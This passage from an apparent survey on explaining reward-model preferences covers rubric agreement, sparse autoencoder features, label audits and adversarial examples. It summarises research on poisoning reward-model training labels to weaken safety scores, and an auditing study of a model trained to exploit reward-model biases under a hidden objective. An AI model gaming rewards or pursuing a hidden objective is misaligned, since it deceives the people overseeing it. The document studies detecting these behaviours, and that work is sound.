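The meaning of the gap depends on what the 64% was measured against, which their account leaves unclear. If both figures measure agreement with the reward model, the lower one means that noisy votes are a poor guide to what the reward model does. If the 64% measures agreement with users' votes, noise in the votes could account for the whole gap. Suppose the reward model predicts a user's vote 75% of the time, and its errors are unrelated to the rubric's. A rubric that matches the reward model on 76% of pairs would then match the votes on 63% of them (0.76 × 0.75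 + 0.24 × 0.25). In either case, the gap doesn't show that people's preferences are harder to put into words than the reward model's.

The remaining quarter is similarly ambiguous, because it may include close calls, the judge's mistakes, preferences confined to a few topics, and properties that nobody has named. Sodhi and colleagues acknowledge that one rubric per domain can be too coarse when preferences vary within a domain, for example between sales reports and legal documents.

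The 76% also needs careful interpretation, because the judge and the reward model can make the same choices for different reasons. A judge that checks facts and a reward model that rewards a confident tone will often agree, since accurate answers tend to sound confident. A successful rubric can also contain lines that don't affect the judge's choices. Deleting each line in turn and measuring agreement again would show which ones do. Showing that the reward model depends on the same properties requires edited responses, as in *RewardExplainer*.

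### Describing the labels

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, start from the human choices and ask how well a few describable features predict them. They convert each response into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one response's embedding from the other's. A sparse autoencoder then learns to represent each difference with 32 features, about four of which are active for a typical pair. A language model reads five pairs with high values of a feature and describes how the responses differ, for example "uses emojis".

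The researchers test each description by having another language model apply it to 300 new pairs. They keep the description if the labels correlate with the feature's values more than chance would explain. Finally, they use the features to predict which response people chose, controlling for the difference in length when they estimate each feature's effect. They call the ways a dataset's responses differ its measurable preferences, and the differences that predict people's choices its expressed preferences.

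The table compares the features with the full embeddings and with a reward model that the researchers trained on each dataset. The values are AUCs, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction. The last row gives the features' improvement over guessing as a share of the reward model's. Arena comes from a public website where users compare chatbots, and HH-RLHF is a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which raters judged helpfulness or harmlessness.

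| | Arena | Community Alignment | HH-RLHF | PRISM | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 0.716 | 0.769 | 0.789 | 0.722 | 0.833 |
| Embeddings of the responses | 0.712 | 0.711 | 0.647 | 0.674 | 0.770 |
| Sparse features | 0.700 | 0.687 | 0.587 | 0.671 | 0.717 |
| Share of the improvement | 93% | 70% | 30% | 77% | 65% |

The average share is 67%. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding, so the figure applies to more subjective conversations.

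Most of the shortfall on HH-RLHF arises before any attempt to name what the raters valued, so the low result does not necessarily mean that they valued things that are hard to name. The reward model is 0.202 ahead of the features, and 0.142 of that is its lead over the full embeddings, which had already lost information that the reward model used. Some of that information concerned how the response fits the prompt, since adding terms that combine the two raised the embeddings' AUC on HH-RLHF from 0.647 to 0.674. Whether an answer is correct for its prompt is easy to say in words but hard to detect from an embedding of the response alone.

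The 67% also overstates how much the descriptions convey, because the predictions used the features' numerical values rather than their descriptions. The average correlation between those values and a language model's judgments based on the descriptions was 0.33, and only about 20 of the 32 features in a typical dataset had a description that passed the test. Movva and colleagues call the descriptions a starting point and recommend reading examples alongside them.

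Other descriptions can fill some of the gap. An earlier method, *Inverse Constitutional AI*, condenses a dataset into written principles from which a language model can reconstruct the labels. Movva and colleagues compared the top ten features from each method on each of five datasets, or 50 features per method. When they put both sets into one regression, 34 of their own features and 21 of the earlier method's still helped to predict people's choices. Each method had therefore missed something that the other had described.

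One subset of the data includes raters' own explanations. Of 5,000 explanations, 60.4% matched at least one of the four features active for that pair, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features chosen at random. The 33.3% match rate for inactive features shows that the matching was lenient. Some explanations matched none of the active features even though the rater had stated a reason plainly, such as a response covering the widest range of interesting content.

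### An accurate description with the wrong reason

The most surprising preference was in Community Alignment, a dataset about values. Responses that emphasised environmental sustainability won 34 percentage points less often than the features would otherwise predict. When Movva and colleagues read the responses, they found that the sustainability advice was usually irrelevant to the question. Indifference to the environment seems a less likely explanation, because 75% of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left.

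The description "emphasises sustainability" predicts these choices well but does not explain them. A reward model trained on the data could learn this surface cue instead of a penalty on irrelevant advice, and so penalise sustainability even when a user asks about it. Testing the model on pairs in which sustainability is relevant would show whether it does.

In Arena, the feature with the largest effect was refusal, which reduced a response's win rate by 31 points. It often marked pairs in which one response properly refused a toxic request and the other complied. To test the effect on reward models, the researchers reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where the feature was strongest and trained a new model. Accuracy on a set of safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, compared with 25% for guessing. This is stronger evidence than prediction alone, because relabeling those pairs changed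 what the reward model learned.

Raters can also disagree so much that no single description fits them all. In Community Alignment, raters generally preferred lists to paragraphs, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% preferred paragraphs. A description of the average rater will often be wrong about those people, even though their preference is simple to state.

### Rewards and attributes chosen in advance

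Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, take a more direct approach and regress a reward model's scores on a fixed list of attributes. Two are targets, helpfulness and harmlessness, which the developers intended to reward. The other 17 are "spoilers", such as eloquence and positive tone, which the model may have learned to reward by accident. GPT-4 Turbo marked each attribute as present or absent in the responses of all 160,800 pairs in HH-RLHF. The regression is

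r(response) = α + Σ β_k·(attribute k is present) + ε,

where α allows for differences between prompts, β_k is the number of points that go with attribute k when the other attributes stay the same, and ε is whatever the attributes fail to account for.

The researchers compared a small open reward model that had not been trained on HH-RLHF with a later version that had also been trained on it. The coefficient for harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09, as the developers would have wanted, and the coefficient for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. The model already rewarded eloquence before it was trained on HH-RLHF, so that preference cannot have originated there.

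The best-known figure in *SEAL* is 26%, which Revel and colleagues call alignment resistance. It is the share of HH-RLHF pairs on which the later reward model gave a higher score to the response the human had rejected. The paper's abstract seems to tie the figure to pairs on which GPT-4 Turbo disagreed with the human, but the calculation covers the whole dataset. The earlier reward model disagreed with the human on 43% of pairs. Training corrected 26% of all pairs, left 18% wrong, and turned another 8% from right to wrong (percentages are rounded).

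ARGO's missing 24% is disagreement between a reward model and a description of it, while *SEAL*'s 26% is disagreement between a reward model and its raters, so the 26% is not a residual in the sense used here. A reward model could have a large amount of one and none of the other. In *SEAL*, the residual corresponds to the variation left in ε.

Many of the pairs in the 26% may have been hard to judge. GPT-4 Turbo's ratings showed no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness on 73% of all pairs. Where they favoured one response, they matched the human label on 86% of the pairs that both reward models got right, but on only 34% of those that both got wrong. The human labels on the pairs that both got wrong may have been mistaken, or the language models may share a bias. New human judgements on those pairs would help decide between these explanations.

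### When every part already has a name

Some developers build a reward model out of named parts from the start, which might seem to remove the residual altogether. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, did this with ArmoRM. It has 19 outputs, or heads, each trained to predict ratings for one objective, such as honesty or verbosity. A small network reads the prompt and gives each head a weight, and the final score is

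R = g₁(x)·r₁ + g₂(x)·r₂ + … + g₁₉(x)·r₁₉,

where the weights g are never negative and add up to one. Safety can count for a lot when a prompt is dangerous and for little in a maths problem. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, cautions against summarising ArmoRM's preferences as a single direction, because the weights change with the prompt.

Every point of the score comes from a head named after the ratings it was trained to predict. But a head may have learned to predict those ratings from something other than the quality in its name. Wang, Xiong and colleagues found that most of the heads correlated strongly with verbosity, and subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each head's score to remove the correlation.

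In a later, unreviewed audit, an independent researcher measured how often each head gave the higher score to the response that people preferred. One head passed on 800 pairs from HH-RLHF, 17 passed on RewardBench, and 18 passed on HelpSteer2, a collection of ratings from NVIDIA.

The contrast is less stark than it looks from these counts. The audit's stated threshold for passing a head was 65% accuracy, well above chance. One head that failed on HH-RLHF was still right 61.3% of the time, more than six standard errors above 50%. On HelpSteer2, the audit passed four heads with accuracies between 57.8% and 64.3%, so at most 14 heads would have met the threshold.

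More basically, predicting people's choices does not test whether a head measures the quality it is named after. The verbosity head chose the preferred response on only 39% of the HH-RLHF pairs, but a perfect measure of verbosity would do just as badly if people in that sample tended to prefer the shorter answer. The researcher therefore built pairs from HelpSteer2 in which the verbosity ratings differed by at least two points and the other ratings by at most one. The verbosity head was right on 95% of these pairs. This is much better evidence that it measures verbosity, although ArmoRM had trained on an earlier NVIDIA collection with the same rating scales.

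A head can also pass for reasons unrelated to its name. On pairs that differed mainly in helpfulness, the helpfulness head was right 67% of the time and the one labelled "safety" 71%. With 200 pairs, that difference could be chance, but the result is no evidence that the helpfulness head measures helpfulness in particular. The audit's names for the heads are also doubtful. They include "engagement", "relevance" and "depth", none of which is among the 19 objectives listed by ArmoRM's developers, several of which concern computer code. Any conclusion about the "safety" head therefore depends on whether its label is correct, although the counts of heads that passed do not.

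### When the residual suggests a missing property

Researchers can look for properties missing from the description in the pairs on which the reward model and the judge disagree. A missing property should leave a pattern in these pairs that mistakes and close calls would not.

The first step is to remove unreliable disagreements between the judge and the reward model. The judge can repeat each comparison several times, with the responses in both orders, and a different language model can apply the same rubric. If the verdict changes, or the reward model's two scores are nearly equal, the pair provides little evidence of a missing property. If most of the disagreements disappear at this stage, the description was more accurate than it seemed. Those that persist may still come from a sentence in the rubric that every judge misreads in the same way.

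New raters can then judge the remaining pairs, on which the rubric and the reward model disagree. If most raters agree with the reward model, it has learned something about people's choices that the rubric leaves out. If most agree with the rubric, the property missing from the rubric is probably a fault in the reward model. We would expect an even split if the preference is brute, but also if it tracks a property on which people are divided.

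The figures from Movva and colleagues already include evidence of this kind. On HH-RLHF, the reward model predicted choices it had not trained on far better than the sparse features did, so much of what the features missed was related to raters' choices. On Arena, the reward model's lead was only 0.016, which suggests that the features missed little that matters to those voters. But the unseen choices came from the same datasets as the training choices, so a surface cue could have improved the reward model's predictions just as much as a real value.

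The topics of the disagreements are informative too. Suppose the residual is 24% overall, but 48% on requests for poems, which make up a fifth of the pairs, and 18% on everything else. Then the rubric is probably missing something about poems. A researcher could write a separate rubric for poems and see whether the residual on new poems falls. If it does, the original rubric was too broad, and the preference could be put into words.

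Some reward models divide prompts into groups during training, which could make such clusters easier to find. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) trains one with 20 specialised parts, or experts, and describes each by the prompts it handles. One expert handles requests for advice or feedback on a personal, professional or academic challenge. A researcher can tell from that description where a preference applies, but not what the expert rewards in the answers.

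If a cluster persists after all this, researchers can train a small model to predict, from the text of new responses, which way the reward model will depart from the rubric. Accurate predictions would mean that the departures follow a pattern missing from the rubric. Failure would be weaker evidence that no pattern exists, because the reward model may detect one that the small model can't.

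## Looking inside the reward model

A researcher with access to a reward model's weights can record every activation, meaning every intermediate number the model computes to produce a score, even when nobody can say which property of the text a preference depends on. Individual activations are hard to interpret because each one often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activations as a sum of a few internal features, so that researchers can measure how much each feature affects the score.

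### From activations to features

Let x be the activations at one layer for one token, typically a few thousand numbers. The autoencoder has a dictionary of M directions, d₁ to d_M, where M is many times larger than the number of activations. An encoder gives each direction a strength z, which is zero for all but a few of them. The reconstruction is

x̂ = b + z₁·d₁ + z₂·d₂ + … + z_M·d_M,

where b is a constant. Training adjusts the encoder and the directions to make the error, e = x − x̂, as small as possible.

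At the last layer, the score is a weighted sum of the activations, so it splits exactly into a contribution from each feature and a contribution from the error. In the invented example below, x has only two numbers and b is zero. The reward model computes the score by multiplying the first number by 0.5 and subtracting the second.

| Part | Share of x | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|
| Feature A | (2.0, 0.0) | 1.00 |
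| Feature B | (0.9, 1.2) | −0.75 |
| Error | (0.1, −0.2) | 0.25 |
| Total | (3.0, 1.0) | 0.50 |

To ablate feature A, the researcher subtracts its share from x and recomputes the score, which falls from 0.50 to −0.50. The reconstruction error has only 0.5% of the squared length of x but contributes half the score. A dictionary can therefore reconstruct the activations closely and still miss much of a preference.

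Ablating a feature at an earlier layer changes the input to the layers after it, so researchers have to rerun those layers for each ablation. This is slow with tens of thousands of features, so they start with attribution patching, which uses the slope of the score to estimate every feature's effect at once. They then ablate only the features with the largest estimates. Finally, a person or a language model reads the texts on which each of these features is strongest and writes a description of the feature.

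### Repeated text and web addresses

Riggs and Brinkmann (2024), in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, applied this method to a reward model trained on HH-RLHF. Its base model was GPT-J, which was already old and had about seven billion parameters. They trained a dictionary of about 32,000 features at each of six layers. They then estimated each feature's effect on the 2,000 pairs with the largest score differences and ablated the 300 features that seemed most important.

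One important feature was active on "I don't know". Ablating it raised one response's score from 4.79 to 6.02. On a prompt where "I don't know" was the intended answer, the reward model gave that answer −7.19 and scored an irrelevant statement that Paris is the capital of France higher.

Another feature was active when a response repeated an earlier one, a behaviour the reward model penalised. Ablating this feature closed only part of the gap between repeated and fresh responses, so the researchers looked for others and found one that was active on punctuation after repeated text. They then tested the explanation on five questions and four paraphrases. Ablation had the largest effect on exact repeats, a small effect on paraphrases and none on responses without repetition, as expected if the description is right. But some of the gap remained even after they ablated the next few features. Ablating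 the five strongest features for web addresses also failed to remove the penalty.

The remaining gap may exist because the preference is spread over many weak features, because part of it passes through the reconstruction error, or because the test responses differed in something besides repetition. Researchers cannot tell these explanations apart by ablation unless they also measure the error's contribution.

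Some features that affected the score were active on film titles and famous people's names, but the researchers could not use such names to write responses with surprising scores. They later suspected that these features respond to items in a list. If so, the features were real, but reading the texts that activated them most had led the researchers to describe them wrongly.

One reader complained that the features looked very superficial, since penalising a response just for containing a web address is a poor rule. Another counted the training labels and found that, among pairs where only one response contained "https://", raters had rejected that response 940 times and chosen it 199 times. For "I don't know" the counts were 230 and 165. The labels therefore support both penalties, especially the one on web addresses. Raters may have had a good reason, such as chatbots inventing addresses,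 but the counts can't show this. The reader also pointed out that the test responses were unlike the training data, so the reward model may behave more sensibly on ordinary text.

Riggs and Brinkmann also report that many features they did not show looked sensible, including ones for grammar and staying on topic, so the features shown are not a fair sample.

### Retraining on labels chosen by feature

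If internal features matter, the comparisons in which they differ most should have an unusually large effect on training. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, tested this with small reward models that had learned from about 102,000 comparisons related to safety. For each of 16,384 features, they calculated

s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C),

where h⁺ is the feature's total activation on chosen responses, h⁻ is its total on rejected ones, and C is a constant that prevents rare features from getting extreme values. With h⁺ = 30, h⁻ = 10 and C = 10, s is 0.4. GPT-4o rated the features with the most extreme values for relevance to safety, and the researchers kept 32 with the top rating.

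They used these features to rank the training pairs by how much safer the chosen response appeared than the rejected one. They poisoned the data by reversing the labels on the highest-ranked pairs, and cleaned it by removing the lowest-ranked pairs. In each case they trained a new reward model and tested it on RewardBench. The table shows the one-billion-parameter model's results for this method and for other ways of choosing which pairs to change.

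| How the pairs were chosen | Safety, 0.5% reversed | Safety, 5% reversed | Chat, 5% reversed | Safety, 4% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pairs changed | 92.3 | 92.3 | 89.4 | 92.3 |
| At random | 93.2 | 92.8 | 84.1 | 93.0 |
| By the reward model's score difference | 89.9 | 77.7 | 57.5 | 92.8 |
| By GPT-4o-mini's ratings | 92.3 | 91.9 | 76.8 | 92.6 |
| By internal features | 83.1 | 71.8 | 91.3 | 94.2 |

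Reversing about 500 labels chosen by feature lowered the safety score by nine points but did not lower performance on ordinary chat. Reversing the same number at random did not lower the safety score. Reversing the labels of pairs chosen by score difference did broader harm.

The gains from removing pairs are much smaller. With random removal, the safety score ranged from 91.2 to 93.0, so a single result of 94.2 could be partly due to chance. But removal by feature beat random removal at all five levels tested, for both sizes of reward model.

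These experiments show that the features can identify comparisons from which a reward model learns about safety. Every result comes from a newly trained model, so the experiments don't show that the original reward model's score depends on those features. To test that, Shi and colleagues ran a small experiment in which they multiplied one feature's activation by five. The scores of the chosen responses rose by 1.04 on average over 20 safety pairs and by 0.02 over 20 chat pairs. The increase for chat was small mainly because the feature is rarely active there, and multiplying zero by five has no effect.

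A feature can be useful even if its description is doubtful. Shi and colleagues list feature 11702 among the unsafe features, which were more active in rejected responses. But GPT-4o and the human annotators both described it in terms of avoiding harm. In one published example, the rejected response is a refusal to explain how to perform a backstab in the video game *Dark Souls*. The feature may respond to excessive caution, which would explain why raters rejected such responses.

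*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* goes further and makes the features the only route to the score. Its developers train an autoencoder on the middle layer of a language model, discard the later layers, and compute the score as a weighted sum of feature strengths:

r = w₁·z₁ + w₂·z₂ + … + w_M·z_M.

The reconstruction error cannot affect this score. When the developers increased the weight of one safety feature, the scores of safe responses to safety prompts rose and the other scores barely changed.

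Feature descriptions can still be inaccurate in such a model. One feature with a positive weight is labeled "Ethical considerations", but a chatbot's standard offer to answer further questions also activates it, so some of the apparent reward for ethics may be a reward for polite endings.

The dictionary also predates reward training, but the developers then retrain the layers beneath it, which can change which texts activate a feature. A control experiment strengthens this concern. Replacing the trained encoder with one that started from random values lowered the RewardBench 2 score from 73.6 to 68.4. The trained encoder was clearly better, but the network could still learn most of what the task required through features that initially had no meaning.

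### What an internal feature establishes

If ablating a feature changes the reward model's scores on new responses, and removing a random direction of the same size does not, then the model computes something that corresponds to the feature, and its scores depend on it. This shows that the feature is real in the narrow sense. It does not show whether people value what the feature responds to, or whether the feature's influence on the scores came from the labels.

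Riggs and Brinkmann suspected that most features in a reward model come from the base model, though they called this an unsubstantiated hypothesis. *SparseRM* (2025) indirectly supports it. It selects features from a language model's representations and trains only a single-layer head to predict preferences from them. If such a head predicts well, the language model already represented many of the differences that raters respond to. Even when a feature is inherited, its influence on the score may come from the preference labels.

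The geometry of the activations also suggests how a brute preference could arise. Suppose the reward model learns from the labels to add one point for each unit of activation along the direction for words of approval. If the base model's direction for "roughly" has a cosine similarity of 0.4 with that direction, each unit of activation along it adds 0.4 points, even if no training pair contained the word.

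Researchers with access to the activations can check for this by running the training comparisons through the model and counting how often the feature differed between the two responses. If it almost never differed, the labels can hardly have supported its influence directly. If it often differed, and raters usually chose the response where it was stronger, the preference probably tracks a real property of the responses. This check works even when nobody can describe the feature, but it can't distinguish a value from a surface cue.

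### How reliable the dictionaries are

These conclusions depend on the autoencoder finding features that the network uses. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions, about 20 active at a time. Some directions were active far more often than others, as in real networks. Four autoencoder designs each explained 71% of the variance in the activations, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

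Both reward-model studies with safety features used TopK, so the worst figures may not apply to them. But all four designs recovered almost only the most common directions. An odd preference that few responses trigger probably depends on a rare feature, the kind these dictionaries are most likely to miss.

Common measures of quality do not reveal the problem. Korznikov and colleagues used activations from real language models to compare ordinary autoencoders with versions in which they fixed some components at random values or kept them close to such values. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the ordinary ones, and 0.73, compared with 0.72, on a test of editing a language model through its features.

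A readable description is also weak evidence that a feature reflects something the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues replaced the weights of language models with random numbers and trained autoencoders on the resulting activations. They had a language model describe the autoencoders' features, then tested how well the descriptions identified the words that activated each feature. In many settings, the descriptions worked about as well for random networks as for trained ones.

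However, features from random networks usually responded to one or a few tokens at every depth, while features from trained networks responded to a wider range in later layers. The pieces of a web address in Riggs and Brinkmann's study are simple enough that a random network might produce features for them too. The effect of these features on the score is therefore much better evidence than their readability.

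The dictionary an autoencoder learns also depends partly on chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. For one autoencoder with 131,000 features, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. TopK autoencoders depended on the seed more than an older design did, although they did best in the artificial test.

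In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) asked whether the features help with practical tasks. They assembled 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question about a text, and trained classifiers on a language model's activations. Adding classifiers based on sparse features to the available methods did not consistently improve results, even when data was scarce or labels were noisy.

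Their examples also show how descriptions fail. One feature identified Italian places almost perfectly, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Another seemed to respond to mentions of living rooms, but it was inactive when the phrase was in French, so a description based only on English text would have been too broad. A third separated human writing from ChatGPT's fairly well by responding to punctuation. It helped the researchers find a surface cue in that dataset, where the ChatGPT texts were more likely to end with a full stop.

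### Features without a description

Some features affect the score even though the texts that activate them have nothing obvious in common. A researcher can still measure such a feature on any new response, find pairs of responses that differ in it but are similar in length, topic and tone, and ask people to choose between them. If people consistently prefer the response with more of the feature, their choices support the reward model's preference for it, even though nobody has yet put into words what they are responding to.

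Before collecting those judgements, the researcher should check that the feature is not an artefact of the autoencoder. One way is to retrain the autoencoder with several seeds. A feature that recurs in most of the resulting dictionaries is unlikely to be an artefact, but one that doesn't may still be real, since many features fail to recur. The researcher can also train an autoencoder on a randomly initialised network of the same design. If a similar feature appears there, it probably reflects simple statistics of the text.

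The opposite problem is a preference that no feature accounts for. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the reconstruction error in language models and divided it into two parts:

e = B·x + n.

The matrix B gives the best linear prediction of the error from the activations, and n is what remains. The linear part accounted for 15% to 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the layer and the autoencoder. Engels and colleagues think it contains features the dictionary has not yet learned. The nonlinear part, n, seemed to contain fewer such features. New autoencoders reconstructed it less well and found features in it that were harder to interpret.

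Larger dictionaries reduced the total error, but in the middle layers the nonlinear part stayed about the same size when the number of active features was held constant. Both parts of the error impaired the language model's predictions in proportion to their size.

A researcher could measure how much of an unexplained score difference in a reward model passes through the linear and nonlinear parts of the error. If most of it passes through the linear part, a larger dictionary might find the missing feature, but a larger dictionary of the same kind is unlikely to help if most of it passes through the nonlinear part.

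Researchers can also check for dictionary error by training a simple classifier on the raw activations to separate responses with unexplained high scores from similar responses without them. If the classifier can separate new responses but no dictionary feature can, the activations contain a pattern that the dictionary missed. If both fail, the pattern may be too complex for either method, or the high scores may have nothing in common.

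### Searching for a planted objective

Researchers can estimate how often such tools succeed by hiding something in a model and asking others to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) did this at Anthropic in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, using a language model that produces text rather than a reward model. They trained it on invented documents claiming that reward models have 52 biases, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them. It also began to exploit the other five, which suggests that it had learned a general objective of doing whatever its training had indicated reward models score highly.

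Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three with access to the model and its training data found the objective, and the one that could only exchange messages with the model did not. All three successful teams found the small set of documents about the biases. The fastest team used sparse autoencoder features that were highly active on those documents. Marks and colleagues say a simpler search based on embeddings could have replicated that team's solution, but they also identified other uses of autoencoders that outperformed the simpler search.

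Three successes are too few to estimate a success rate. Even if each team had only a 50% chance of success, all three would succeed one time in eight. All the teams also examined the same model, so the result is weak evidence about other hidden objectives. The researchers acknowledge that the game may have been unrealistically easy for teams with the data, because some of the documents stated the biases outright. No such documents would exist for a preference that a reward model picked up from thousands of unrelated comparisons.

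In a closer test for reward models, researchers would alter some training labels to plant preferences of varying subtlety, including some that depend on rare features. Auditors would then search for these preferences with and without a feature dictionary, and the proportion they missed would show how often each kind of search fails.

### What would count as good evidence

An undescribed feature is a stronger candidate for something real if it predates reward training, recurs across models and predicts an outside measurement.

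A researcher can check whether the feature predates reward training by running the same texts through the base model and seeing whether the feature's direction is active on the same ones. If it is, reward training did not create the feature from accidents in the labels. To check whether the feature recurs, the researcher can train a dictionary on a separately built reward model and look for a feature whose activation rises and falls on the same responses. Comparing the two features' directions would be meaningless, because two networks can represent the same thing along different directions.

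A brute preference could pass both checks because most base models learn from similar collections of human writing. The apparent preference for common English words might be one example.

The outside measurement should therefore carry the most weight. Kantamneni and colleagues found an example in a dataset of sentences labeled for grammaticality. One language model feature seemed to activate on ungrammatical text, but it was also often active on sentences labeled grammatical. Many of those sentences turned out to contain mistakes. The researchers had three other language models vote on 1,000 sentences, and the majority disagreed with 25% of the original labels. On the sentences with disputed labels, the feature matched the majority better than a classifier trained on the original labels did.

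The evidence has limits. Across all the sentences, the feature and the classifier matched the majority about equally often, so the feature must have done worse where the labels were right. The voters were also language models, which may share the feature's errors. Still, the researchers tested the feature where it disagreed with the labels, and a reward model's unexplained features also need testing where they disagree with the labels. For the invented preference for "roughly", a useful outside measurement would be how far each answer's figures are from the correct ones. If an undescribed feature predicted those errors in pairs where raters had chosen the less accurate answer, it would be responding to something the raters had missed and would probably care about.

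The researcher has to choose the feature and the measurement before looking at the results. With 16,384 features and a significance threshold of one in a thousand, about 16 features would appear to predict any given measurement by chance.

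## Unexplained signals in other AI models that were checked against known facts

An unexplained preference in a reward model is hard to check against an outside measurement when people's judgements are the only standard available. Researchers in other fields could check their networks' predictions against patient records or game results, and some of those networks succeeded by using patterns that no one could see. The tests that worked there can be adapted to reward models, although the standard of comparison is weaker.

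### Photographs with the wrong labels

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that someone has altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a network misclassify it. Researchers used to treat these errors mainly as flaws in the network. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the alteration often adds a pattern that really is more common in images of the class the network mistakenly chooses.

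They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero, which means that it goes with the correct label. It is non-robust if the average falls below zero once an adversary has made the worst small alteration allowed to each image. The experiment tests whether non-robust features are enough to classify ordinary photographs:

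1. The researchers trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.
2. For each training photograph, they picked a target class, either at random or by a fixed rule (for example, from dog to frog).
3. They altered the photograph slightly until the classifier assigned it to the target class.
4. They gave the altered photograph the target class as its label. To a person, it was simply a dog with the label "frog".
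5. They trained a new network on these photographs alone, and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

The new network correctly classified 63.3% of the test photographs after random relabelling and 43.7% after relabelling by the fixed rule. Guessing would give 10%, and a network trained on the original data reached 95.3%.

The result from the fixed rule is more convincing. Every training photograph labelled "frog" showed a dog, so a network that relied on what people can see would have labelled dogs as frogs and done worse than guessing. The new network must have learned from the alterations, and what it learned also helped it recognise real frogs.

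The results with random relabelling have another possible explanation. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, pointed out that an alteration might slightly strengthen an ordinary, visible feature of the target class, and that a new network could learn from this faint trace. He estimated that such traces could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy. Ilyas and his co-authors replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) that a faint trace of a frog cannot outweigh a clearly visible dog, and that they had designed the fixed rule partly to address this problem.

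Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, got a similar result without altering any images. A network trained on photographs with only wrong labels could still classify new photographs correctly. Engstrom and colleagues suggest that if an imperfect network labels a horse on grass as a frog because many frogs in its training data had green backgrounds, a second network trained on that label could learn to associate green with frogs. A model's errors can therefore carry real information about its training data.

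### Alterations that teach a new network nothing

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) showed that some adversarial examples contain no such information. He trained ten more classifiers from different random starting weights, then searched for alterations that fooled the original classifier while the other ten still gave the right answer. He repeated the relabelling experiment with the fixed rule. The last column of the table gives the share of test photographs on which the new network followed the fixed rule, for example by calling a dog a frog.

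| Alterations | Fooled the original classifier | Fooled a newly trained classifier | New network correct on ordinary photographs | New network applied the fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's method | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

Both kinds of alteration fooled the original classifier almost every time, so its behaviour could not have revealed the difference between them. The difference appeared only with other networks. Nakkiran's alterations did not fool a new classifier, and a network trained on photographs altered this way learned only what was visible in them.

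In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues accept the result and say they never meant to claim that adversarial examples cannot be bugs. They also think the result strengthens the connection between transfer and useful patterns. In their own experiment with five network designs, those that learned more from the relabelled photographs were also fooled more often by the original alterations. Nakkiran's examples fit the lower end of this trend.

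Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, reproduced both sides' experiments and found another difference. After small random changes, such as flips, crops and rotations, standard adversarial examples kept the target label 95.1% of the time, but 85.7% of those made by Nakkiran's method went back to the original label. They also found that the weakest attacks tend to exploit bugs, while stronger ones mostly exploit patterns in the data. They expect most real cases to fall between the two.

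### What the invisible patterns might be

Even when a pattern passes these tests, researchers disagree about whether it is a real feature. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked whether non-robust features help networks that learn in other ways, such as by filling in hidden parts of an image. They divided the accuracy a network reached with only one type of feature by the accuracy it reached with the original images, and took the lowest ratio across four ways of learning. On CIFAR-10, this was 0.307 for non-robust features and 0.791 for robust ones. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that work for one way of learning.

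That conclusion depends on a demanding definition of "real", because a pattern can carry information about an image's class and still be of little use to a network that is learning something other than classes. But the result shows that transfer to a similar learner is weaker evidence that a pattern is real than transfer to a different kind of learner.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, offer another explanation. Through superposition, networks can represent more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap. An attacker can then activate "frog" by slightly activating many unrelated features that overlap with it. On this view, the alteration looks like noise because it is a jumble of ordinary features, and a new network can learn from it because each of those features is useful. In small artificial networks,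 more superposition made attacks easier, and training against attacks reduced superposition. In a real image classifier, Gorton and Lewis could test only the effect of such training, using an indirect measure of superposition, so they do not claim to have shown that superposition is the sole cause of adversarial examples.

People may also perceive more of these patterns than they realise. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed which label a computer would give to an adversarial image. They did better than chance on most of the images.

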